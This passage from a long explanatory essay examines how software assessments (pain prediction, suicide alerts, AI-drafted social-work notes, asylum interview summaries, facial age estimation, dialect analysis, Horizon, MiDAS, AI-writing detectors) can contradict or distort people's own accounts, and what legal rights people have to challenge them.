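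The network's predictions explained about 61% more of the variation in patients' pain than the standard grades did, but still only about 16% of it. An X-ray can therefore provide useful support for a patient's account, but one that shows little damage is a weak reason to doubt her. A clinic would be wrong to use the network to reject complaints of pain, because the network isn't accurate enough for that.

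### Warnings about distress

In predicting suicide risk, the machine more often contradicts people who say they are well. The hospital studies described earlier found that many people who later attempted suicide had denied suicidal thoughts, and that most warnings based on medical records were false alarms.

Phones could in principle supply fresher evidence, such as changes in sleep, movement and calls, but these changes can have different causes. A student who stays in her room for a week may be depressed or studying for an exam. In 2022, Xuhai Xu and colleagues tested published methods for detecting depression from phones and wearable devices on several years of student data. The methods did little better than chance when the researchers trained them on one group and tested them on another.

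The value of a warning also depends on what people do next. The US veterans' health service uses a program called REACH VET to identify the patients in the top 0.1% for predicted suicide risk. A clinician then reviews each veteran's care and gets in touch. In 2021 John McCarthy and colleagues found that veterans in the program attended more appointments and had slightly fewer recorded suicide attempts, but found no difference in deaths. The clinician doesn't need to decide whether a veteran who denies suicidal thoughts is lying, because a call about a missed appointment may help him either way.

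Many American school districts use software such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write on school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months, the Associated Press reported in August 2025. School officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms set off by homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Some of these hospitalizations may have saved lives, but the counts do not show how many of the pupils were in danger or how many would have accepted help voluntarily.

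When software flags a pupil as possibly suicidal and she denies it, she is often contradicting something she wrote herself. She may have been more honest when she thought no adult was reading. She may also have been writing a story, quoting a song or joking with a friend, and the software cannot check with her which it was. Anyone who asks her about it should show her the passage so that she can explain it.

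Chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress. Software detects possible signs of self-harm, and a small team of people reviews them before contacting the parents. The company acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms.

The next month, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of all its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose software detected 90% of these users and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so 12% of its flags would be right. Human reviewers could remove many of the wrong flags, but they would have to judge from the conversation alone, without questioning the teenager. A parent who receives the alert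 can ask the teenager, and will learn more by treating the alert as a reason to talk than as a diagnosis.

### Being told how you feel

People may change their minds about themselves to fit what a machine reports. In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed men pictures of women while playing sounds he had chosen in advance, which the men believed were their own heartbeats. The men tended to rate a woman as more attractive if their heartbeat seemed to change when they saw her picture.

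In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and colleagues showed participants readings from a sensor that measures sweat on the skin, which rises with many kinds of arousal. They told some participants that the readings were a sign of stress and described them to others in positive terms. The description influenced how participants judged their own emotions. In a related survey, many people expected such devices to measure their feelings objectively.

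In *Dice in the Black Box* (2017), Springer, Hollis and Whittaker had participants write about their experiences while a system appeared to rate the emotion in the text. The ratings were random, but many participants found them accurate. People can usually recall some feeling that fits a rating, especially when they have just written about a mixed experience.

Such feedback may change the feeling itself. In 2016 Jean Costa and colleagues gave people a wrist device that vibrated at the pace of a slow heartbeat before a stressful task. Those who believed they were feeling their own pulse became less anxious than those who knew it was a vibration. Someone who reports feeling calm after this kind of feedback may be right, even though the device gave a false heart rate.

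People have more reason to defer to a machine about their sleep, since they cannot observe themselves sleeping. They do know how tired they feel in the morning, but false feedback can alter that feeling too. In 2018 Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues gave people with insomnia a wrist tracker and invented reports of how they had slept. Those who received bad reports felt sleepier, less alert and in a worse mood during the day than those who received good ones. In a 2014 experiment by Christina Draganich and Kristi Erdal, false information about sleep quality also affected people's scores on a test of attention and mental arithmetic.

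Some people keep believing a machine's report despite better evidence. In 2017, Kelly Glazer Baron and colleagues described a patient whose laboratory sleep test showed that she slept deeply. She asked why her Fitbit showed that she was sleeping poorly.

These effects complicate any test that compares a machine with people's own accounts. If users see a stress rating before they answer a question about stress, their answers may move towards the rating, and the device will seem more accurate than it is. Likewise, if the nurse in the clinic wants the patient's answer to count as separate evidence, she should ask how the patient has been feeling before she mentions the warning on her screen.

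## What happens when software checks or summarises a person's account?

Officials who decide about social care or asylum often work from a written record of what someone said, rather than hearing it directly as a nurse does when asking how a patient feels. Software now writes many of those records. Other software checks a single statement in an account, such as an asylum seeker's stated age or country of origin.

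A mistake in a summary is harder to spot than a mistake in a risk score, because readers can see that a score comes from a machine but are likely to take a summary for the person's own statement.

### AI notes in social work

Tools such as Magic Notes record a conversation between a social worker and a client, transcribe it and draft the official document. According to CARE (2026), a Christian campaign group, 85 British councils use AI transcription in social care. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, examined these tools in its February 2026 report "Scribe and prejudice?". CASCAIDr (2026), an advice service on care law, explains that the researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, between spring and autumn 2025 and covered 17 councils in England and Scotland.

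Most of the social workers in the research saved time by using AI transcription tools. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the results at a webinar recorded in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. Some could work normal hours for the first time in years. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. One used the time she saved to message children about ordinary things, such as their day at school. If a child talks more freely as a result, the tool has helped produce a better account before anyone summarises it.

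But the tools also produced false information. One social worker described a draft that indicated suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. CARE reports that such false warnings have reached official records. A colleague who reads one may arrange a psychiatric assessment or doubt whether a mother can look after her children. If the mother then says she has never felt suicidal, she will seem to contradict something she said earlier.

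The social worker who was in the room is well placed to catch such a mistake, and social workers in the study accepted full responsibility for what went into the file. But according to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, they varied significantly in their views of how reliable the tools were and what human checking involved. Not having to take notes improves meetings but also makes the draft harder to check. The social worker can compare it only with her memory or the full recording, and listening to the recording again would use up the time she had saved.

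Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, said at the same webinar that staff in a pilot there had saved up to nine hours a week. He compared the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist built in. That comparison fits a transcript but not a summary, because summarising involves deciding what to leave out, which a typist doesn't do. Morgan's staff must edit every note before filing it, and their managers check that the records are personal to the family and don't look as if AI had written them. But a manager who was not at the meeting may find a note personal and well written without being able to tell that it is wrong.

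Thirty-nine interviews can show what kinds of mistake occur, but not how often. Councils could measure that by comparing a sample of notes with the recordings. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Parker (2026), of the Institute, argues in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the study, that the tools could be transformative but need proper testing, regulation and guidance.

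### The same record, with the sex changed

A summary can be misleading even when nothing in it is made up. In 2025 Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics copied the care records of 617 older people from a London council, changing the person's sex in each copy. Language models then summarised both versions, producing nearly 30,000 pairs of summaries. Because both versions described the same needs, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

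Google's Gemma, a small model released in February 2024, used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men than for women. In one pair of summaries, it described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and the woman as independent despite her limitations and able to look after herself. Meta's Llama 3, released the same year, showed no such difference.

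Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary plays down her difficulties could receive less help. Rickman did not test whether such summaries would change a social worker's decision, and nobody has shown that councils use Gemma. The model is almost three years old and far weaker than current ones. The contrast with Llama 3 suggests that only some models have this fault and that a council could test for it before buying. A social worker would struggle to notice it, because she sees only one summary of each client, and each may look reasonable by itself.

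### Summaries of asylum interviews

The transcript of a British asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to condense it. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that the department gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April. The tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its figures come from ministers' letters and answers to Parliament and from freedom of information requests.

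The official case for the tool rests on a 2024 pilot described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision.

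People are poor judges of what influences them, like the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that never existed. The finding about decision quality is also weakened because specialists read every summary in the trial before the caseworkers did, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore tested what caseworkers do with summaries that someone has already checked. Even then, 23% of surveyed users were not fully confident in the information, although that is only about six of 26 caseworkers.

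After the rollout, the Home Office checked far fewer summaries. Its specialists examined 203 between April and July 2026. The Home Office has not published the total number of summaries, but the Open Rights Group estimates that specialists checked about 0.3%, assuming caseworkers handled roughly 70,000 cases in that time. Caseworkers now receive almost all summaries unchecked, including the kind that specialists would have removed from the pilot.

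### What counts as a failure

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 of the 203 summaries passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Any summary that fails or that a specialist flags goes to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. The second reviewers must therefore have cleared at least 15 of the original 45.

The 30 repeated failures make up 15% of the sample, which is the safer figure. If the Home Office chose the sample of 203 at random, the true rate probably lies between about 10% and 20%. The Open Rights Group describes both 22% and 15% as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. But the specialists in the pilot used a different test, so the comparison doesn't show that the tool has got worse.

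Under the current test, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low relevance score does not make a summary fail. A specialist could still fail a summary as not useful if it omits the central part of a claim. A summary that gives a good general idea of the claim but omits a decisive detail would probably pass.

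Suppose a woman says in her interview that soldiers came to her house twice, first to ask about her brother and a month later to arrest her. The summary accurately describes the arrest but omits the first visit. If she mentions that visit at a later hearing, she may seem to have added it to strengthen her case. A caseworker who doesn't know the transcript can't notice the omission. The summaries in the pilot also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. References would help caseworkers check the statements in a summary, but wouldn't help them find what had been left out.

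A newer model might not solve this problem either. In an informal test of four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, Illingworth found that the factual errors had gone but the omissions remained.

The woman herself would notice the missing visit at once. She may correct the record of her interview, but she can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell her that it exists. Anna Turley, the minister responsible, confirmed in August that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used". Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. That number is a poor measure of the summaries' quality, since few busy people report mistakes voluntarily.

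The government's main answer is that the summary does not replace anything. Turley's predecessor, Norris (2026), stated in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead. This goes a little too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and caseworkers in the pilot said that the summaries refreshed their memories. But a third is a large saving for someone who still reads every page with care. The Home Office could settle the question by testing whether caseworkers with summaries remember as much of the transcript as those without.

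Routine quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but they don't cover the AI summary. The promised gain in speed is hard to see in the national figures. The Open Rights Group calculates that monthly first decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Many other things affect these numbers, so they are weak evidence about the tool.

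The official inspector of borders and immigration is considering whether to investigate the Home Office's asylum tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish new evaluations.

### Estimating an asylum seeker's age from a photograph

A summary changes what the decision-maker knows about an account, while an age estimate checks one claim in the account, "I am sixteen", against evidence that is independent of what the young person says.

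In its May 2026 guide, the Home Office planned to test facial age estimation during 2026 before introducing it at the border in 2027. Ministers had hoped to introduce it in 2026, according to a statement to the UK Parliament. Biometric Update reported in *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* that the department has signed a three-year, £322,000 contract with a British company, Akhter Computers, and that the German firm Cognitec will provide the biometrics.

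The government argues that some adults pose as children to avoid removal and get the protection given to children. This can endanger real children, because officials may house an adult with them. In the year to March 2026, officials assessed the ages of more than 6,400 people who said they were children, and initially found 43% to be adults, according to POST. Some of those findings were wrong, so 43% is not the share who lied.

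The government's case also rests partly on the weakness of the existing method. Officers judge age from appearance and demeanour, and nobody can measure how well a particular officer does it. Jha cites an inspection of 100 initial decisions from 2023 and 2024. Local councils later decided the ages of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. The people who reach a council probably have the strongest claims, so the error rate for all initial decisions will be lower than 76%, but the record is still poor. Researchers can at least test software on thousands of faces before anyone uses it, and a photograph is less intrusive than the X-rays of teeth and wrists that an earlier government planned.

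The harm from the software's errors depends on the estimated age at which officials treat someone as an adult. Suppose its estimates are off by two and a half years on average, as the best systems' are around these ages, and are too high as often as too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, the software would classify people as adults at the following rates.

| True age | Cut-off at 18 | Cut-off at 21 | Cut-off at 23 |
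|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% | 6% | 1% |
| 17 | 37% | 10% | 3% |
| 20 | 74% | 37% | 17% |
| 25 | 99% | 90% | 74% |

*An illustration, not the results of a test.*

A cut-off at 18 would classify more than a third of 17-year-olds as adults. A cut-off at 23 would avoid this error for nearly all of them, but would also treat five in six 20-year-olds as possible children. The software can help identify a 30-year-old man who claims to be 16, but it is of little use in the more common dispute over whether someone is 17 or 19.

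Real results may be worse than those in the table. *Asylum by Algorithm*, a June 2026 investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports, drew on a leaked Home Office evaluation. With the poor-quality photographs typical at the border, the system evaluated classified more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults, compared with 26% in the table. If the cut-off was 18, most of its estimates for 16-year-olds were at least two years too high, so it would be consistently overestimating their ages, not just making errors in both directions. Better cameras or a higher cut-off might fix this, and the Home Office is still running trials.

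The technology also performed worse on some groups, notably Africans, in the Home Office's own tests, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026). An average error for everyone hides such differences. If the software typically overestimated one group's ages by two years, a cut-off at 21 would classify 26% of that group's 17-year-olds as adults, instead of 10%. Many of the young people who reach Britain without papers come from countries such as Sudan and Eritrea, so this affects the people officers would use the software on most.

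### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The Home Office calls facial age estimation software a "supplementary tool" and says officers will not rely on it for a definitive decision (Winson, *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology*). It will not replace the fuller assessments in which social workers interview the young person and look into their background.

Border officers must give a young person the benefit of the doubt unless they see very strong signs of adulthood. The Supreme Court upheld this policy in 2021 and ruled that people should challenge wrong decisions individually.

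An officer who is unsure of a person's age must already treat them as a child. If officers consult the software only when they are unsure, its estimate can therefore only change the result from child to adult. To protect children as well, officers would have to consult it before classifying someone as an adult, and not go ahead if the estimate was young. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a group of charities, accepts that the technology could help with initial decisions but has significant concerns about it, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

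An officer may also give the software too much weight when it agrees with her. She thinks from the young man's face that he is an adult, and the software estimates that he is 22. Because both judgements are based on the same face, the estimate is not an independent second opinion, and a hard journey, a beard or poor lighting could distort both judgements. His account of his schooling, his younger sisters' ages or the year his father died would be more independent evidence, but it takes time to hear and check. Jha's objection to making the estimate early is strongest here, because the officer will usually have the number before anyone has asked him about these things.

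### Judging origin from a voice

Asylum officials also need to know where applicants come from, because their need for protection depends on what would happen to them there. When applicants have no documents, interviewers ask about local geography, customs and politics. Germany was the first European country to add software that analyses the applicant's speech (Vallorani, 2026, *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence*).

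The applicant describes a picture in their native language over a special telephone. The software compares the recording with voice samples in its databases and gives a percentage for each likely origin. An official can then compare the result with the applicant's claim to come from, say, Syria.

The method is quick and works without identity papers, and faking an accent may be harder than memorising the name of a river. It can also help a truthful person who knows little about local politics, perhaps because she left as a child or never went to school.

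German authorities have acknowledged a 15% margin of error. If this is the share of speakers the software gets wrong, 150 of every 1,000 truthful applicants would get a result that contradicts them. The figure is an average, and the errors probably fall unevenly. The authorities bought a collection of Levantine Arabic recordings from the University of Pennsylvania, but they have not disclosed where most of the samples come from, so outsiders can't check whether the databases include minority dialects or remote regions. Linguists have only partial knowledge of how people speak in some places, such as parts of Afghanistan, and war can change local speech quickly as people move.

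Even software that recognised dialects perfectly could not determine a person's nationality. Kurds in Syria, Turkey and Iraq speak related dialects that cross the borders, and a child who grows up in a refugee camp may speak like the neighbours instead of like her parents. In guidelines published in 2004, an international group of linguists advised that language analysis can help to show where someone learned to speak, but cannot reliably determine nationality, which is a political status with no necessary connection to language.

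The software is more useful to the official for prompting questions than for catching liars. If the result points to Iraq and the applicant says she is Syrian, the official can tell her about the result and ask where she lived as a child and who brought her up. She may explain that her mother was Iraqi, or that she spent ten years in a camp across the border. The recording can't contain these facts, but relatives, school records or people from the camp may be able to confirm them.

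## Can a person dispute what a machine has reported?

An asylum seeker cannot explain why software placed her accent in Iraq unless an official tells her about the result. Many people never hear of a machine's report about them. The Home Office, for example, does not tell asylum seekers that software summarises their interviews. Others, like Eric Loomis, learn the result but not how the software calculated it.

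Even someone who has seen a report and its inputs may struggle to prove it wrong. Kathryn, the patient in Michigan, could have asked her vet to confirm who had taken the drugs. But if software reports missing money when none is missing, the accused person has to prove that nothing happened, and the only evidence may be inside that same software.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters ran most branches as independent businesses. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed it should have, the Post Office made the sub-postmaster repay the difference. If the software recorded a £1,000 deposit twice, the branch would seem to be £1,000 short. The sub-postmaster could count the money again, but only Fujitsu could search the archive that recorded every keystroke.

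Courts presumed that Horizon's figures were accurate and convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, according to Computer Weekly. One was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault and repeatedly asked for more of its data. A jury still convicted her in 2010 of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

The sub-postmasters won only after 555 of them sued the Post Office together. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. One person acting alone could hardly have shown such a pattern, especially as the Post Office's helpline staff had told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having problems. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the convictions at once.

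### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's output in an English criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly and that nobody had misused it. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section. Parliament did so in 1999, with effect from 2000. Since then courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

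A defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence that is unlikely to be available without access to the system, according to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the party who has to find this evidence often knows the least about the technology.

Without the presumption that computers work correctly, trials would take much longer, because prosecutors would have to prove that every device behind a phone record, bank statement or breath test had worked. Some lawyers also blame the Horizon convictions on poor disclosure. The Post Office and Fujitsu knew of faults, and the presumption would have done less harm if they had told the defendants. But a defendant who has never heard of an error log cannot tell that one is missing from the evidence, and disclosure doesn't help against a fault that nobody has found yet.

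Reformers have suggested ways to avoid testing every computer. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) introduced a proposal that nine lawyers and computer scientists had sent to the ministry. They wanted anyone relying on computer evidence to first disclose the system's known errors and audits. That party would have to prove that the evidence was unaffected only if the disclosure revealed a problem. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) proposed shifting the burden of proof to the prosecution, because even experts find some systems hard to understand.

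In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. The amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would still have let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function. In Germany, a system must pass formal tests before a court can rely on its output.

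The amendment's supporters withdrew it after the minister indicated that she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. Arbuthnot objected that this would leave the presumption in place. Another peer asked how someone harmed by a computer error could argue their case "without having proper access to the system", according to Westminster Brief.

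Progress since then has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, did not have computer evidence on its agenda in June, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026). The committee also agreed that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption about computers also comes from the common law, so new rules may not be able to remove it. The changes that took effect on 5 October, in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not alter the parts on hearsay and expert evidence.

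A defendant in England can demand that the prosecution disclose any material that might undermine its case, and can call an expert. But the prosecution has to prove that the computer worked only if the defendant first produces some evidence that it did not. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the courts service's own system that caused evidence to disappear or be overwritten.

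### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for people who had obtained benefits by fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the system decided many cases, including some dating back to 2007, and imposed penalties without any human involvement, according to Government Technology.

Employers report each worker's total pay for a three-month quarter, and the agency often made the mistake of spreading this total evenly over the weeks. A woman might earn $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lose her job and truthfully report no earnings for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, her pay comes to about $460 a week, so she would seem to have lied in her reports for the last seven weeks.

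She could have cleared this up with a payslip if she had known about the accusation. But the agency sent many of its questions to online accounts that people had stopped using after they found work, and it treated silence as a sign of guilt. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

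The agency later reviewed its findings. The first column below comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

| | Software decided alone | Staff had some involvement |
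|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

*The second column covers about half of the 28,000 such cases, because the review was still under way in May 2017.*

The 93% is the share of the software's fraud findings that were wrong, not its error rate across all benefit claims. Findings that involved staff were wrong much less often, but staff may have handled different kinds of case, and almost half of those findings were still wrong. In 72% of the reversals in the second column, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. Staff who look at the same averaged figure have no better evidence than the software used.

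The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and bound itself to the change in a legal agreement in February 2017. In August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. About 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), and some waited nearly nine years for a further $20 million settlement. As with Horizon, most people wrongly accused because of the software got redress through a mass review or a lawsuit, not by disputing their own cases.

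### Students whom software accuses of using AI

An AI-writing detector estimates how closely an essay resembles a chatbot's output. Teachers who suspect plagiarism can usually find the text that a student copied, but a detector's estimate doesn't come with a source they can check. A student who wrote every word herself has no document that proves she didn't use a chatbot.

The error rates of AI-writing detectors depend on the product and the writer. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers for a language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written. They did far better on essays by American schoolchildren, probably because people writing in a second language tend to use simpler and more predictable wording, which the detectors treated as a sign of AI.

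Some products have improved a lot since then. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four detectors on nearly 2,000 passages by people and on AI-written versions of them. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook one for the other, while an open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of the human passages. But the passages came from sources such as news articles, novels and reviews, and each was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Students often write an essay themselves and then use software to correct the grammar, and it is not obvious how a detector should classify the result.

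Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, states a false positive rate below 1% for essays that it reports as more than 20% AI-written. At a rate of 1%, a student who submits 30 honest essays during a degree would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably are not, because a detector that mistakes someone's style for a chatbot's once is likely to do so again. Fewer students would then face a false accusation, but those who did might face several, and a teacher could easily take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

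Universities disagree about what to do when a detector flags a paper as AI-written. Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, noting that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers it submitted the year before. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university asked some students for their notes and internet search histories. It dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating, and stopped using the detector in March 2025. Other universities keep a detector but treat a flag only as a reason to investigate, as Turnitin advises.

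A student under investigation may be able to produce earlier drafts or the document's editing history, or explain her argument in person. Such checkable details help separate honest people from liars. But a student who wrote the essay in one sitting may have no drafts, and a nervous one may explain good work badly. A university that requires such proof from everyone the software flags has in effect adopted its own presumption that computers work.

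### When people doubt their own memory

People may also stop disputing a report because they start to believe it. In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel asked 75 students to type letters that another person read aloud, and warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer then crashed, although nobody had pressed the key, and the experimenter accused each student of pressing it. All of them denied it at first.

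In some sessions, the person reading the letters, who was working with the researchers, claimed to have seen the student press the key. Overall, 69% of the students signed a confession, and 28% later told someone they thought was another participant that they had caused the crash. Of the students who typed fast and faced the false witness, all signed, 65% seemed to believe they had caused the crash, and 35% invented details of how it happened.

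In 2009, Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade tested how people respond when a machine's record is used as false evidence against them. Participants played a gambling game on a computer, and the researchers later falsely accused them of taking money they should have returned. The researchers told some participants that a video showed the cheating, and showed others a doctored video. Every participant signed a confession, but those who saw the video were more likely to sign without resistance and to believe they had cheated than those who were only told about it.

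Later experiments produced similar results, though the size of the effect varied. Robert Horselenberg and colleagues repeated the typing experiment in 2003 with a financial penalty for pressing the key, and 82% of participants still signed. In 2008 Jessica Klaver and colleagues found that people confessed much less often when they were unlikely to hit the forbidden key by accident. A false report is therefore most persuasive when it concerns something a person could have done without noticing. A sub-postmaster entering hundreds of transactions a day could well believe that she had mistyped one, but not that she had taken £74,000 in cash home.

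Confidence in machines can also lead innocent people to confess without doubting themselves. In 2011 Jennifer Perillo and Saul Kassin told some participants in the typing experiment that a computer had recorded their keystrokes and that the record would soon be available. This was a bluff, and they did not say what the record would show. Innocent participants who heard the bluff confessed more often, and some explained that they had expected the record to clear them.

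These experiments involved small accusations, and signing a form to please an experimenter is easier than admitting a crime to the police. But they are a good reason not to treat an admission as independent confirmation of a machine's report if the person had already seen the report. People need to see a report to rebut it, but an investigator, like the nurse, can largely avoid the problem by asking for the person's own account first.

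### What people in Europe can demand

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to get a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Organizations may make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, under a law that includes safeguards, or where a contract requires them. If the decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can give their side, contest the result, and demand that a human review it.

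An organization might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

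The ruling makes a person's rights depend on whether the people who use a score defer to it. Applicants can invoke Article 22 against the company that produced the scores if a bank almost always refuses people with low scores, but usually not if the bank's staff really weigh the score against other evidence. A single applicant cannot know how often the bank follows the score, so she may need a regulator or a court to find out.

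In February 2025 the court decided what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear account of which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Glenn Rodríguez had to compare his score with other prisoners' to learn how a different answer to question 19 would have changed his. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

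Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does, but people can still demand to be told about a significant one, respond to it, contest it and have a human review it. Under both laws, the reviewer may look at the same evidence and reach the same conclusion.

The EU's AI Act mainly imposes duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organizations that use them. Its ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools took effect in February 2025, so an employee can usually object to any use of it, not only to a wrong result. Elsewhere, since August 2026, organizations have generally had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. Systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime are exempt from this requirement.

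The EU AI Act classes AI polygraphs for migration, asylum and border control as high-risk rather than banning them, and does the same for many other systems that assess people. The staff who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. An authority that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a resulting decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

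The duties on oversight and notice were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for systems of this kind. The postponement also covers the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so people may get little use from Article 86 before then. Even afterwards, asylum seekers will not be able to look up which systems a border agency uses, because authorities register them in a non-public part of the EU's database. A duty to be aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since Skitka's students still followed many false prompts after learning about the bias.

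### The proposed American rule on AI evidence

In United States federal courts, people can cross-examine witnesses but not software. If an expert witness uses AI to reach a conclusion, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling the expert to show that the methods are reliable. But a lawyer might instead call an employee who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to such a witness, who could not answer questions about how the system works.

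A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring the side that offers the AI's output to meet the same standards of reliability. A committee of judges and lawyers published a first version for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it decided not to go ahead for now, and revised the text. Under the new version, the side offering the output would normally have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. It would also have to give the other side enough notice to prepare a response.

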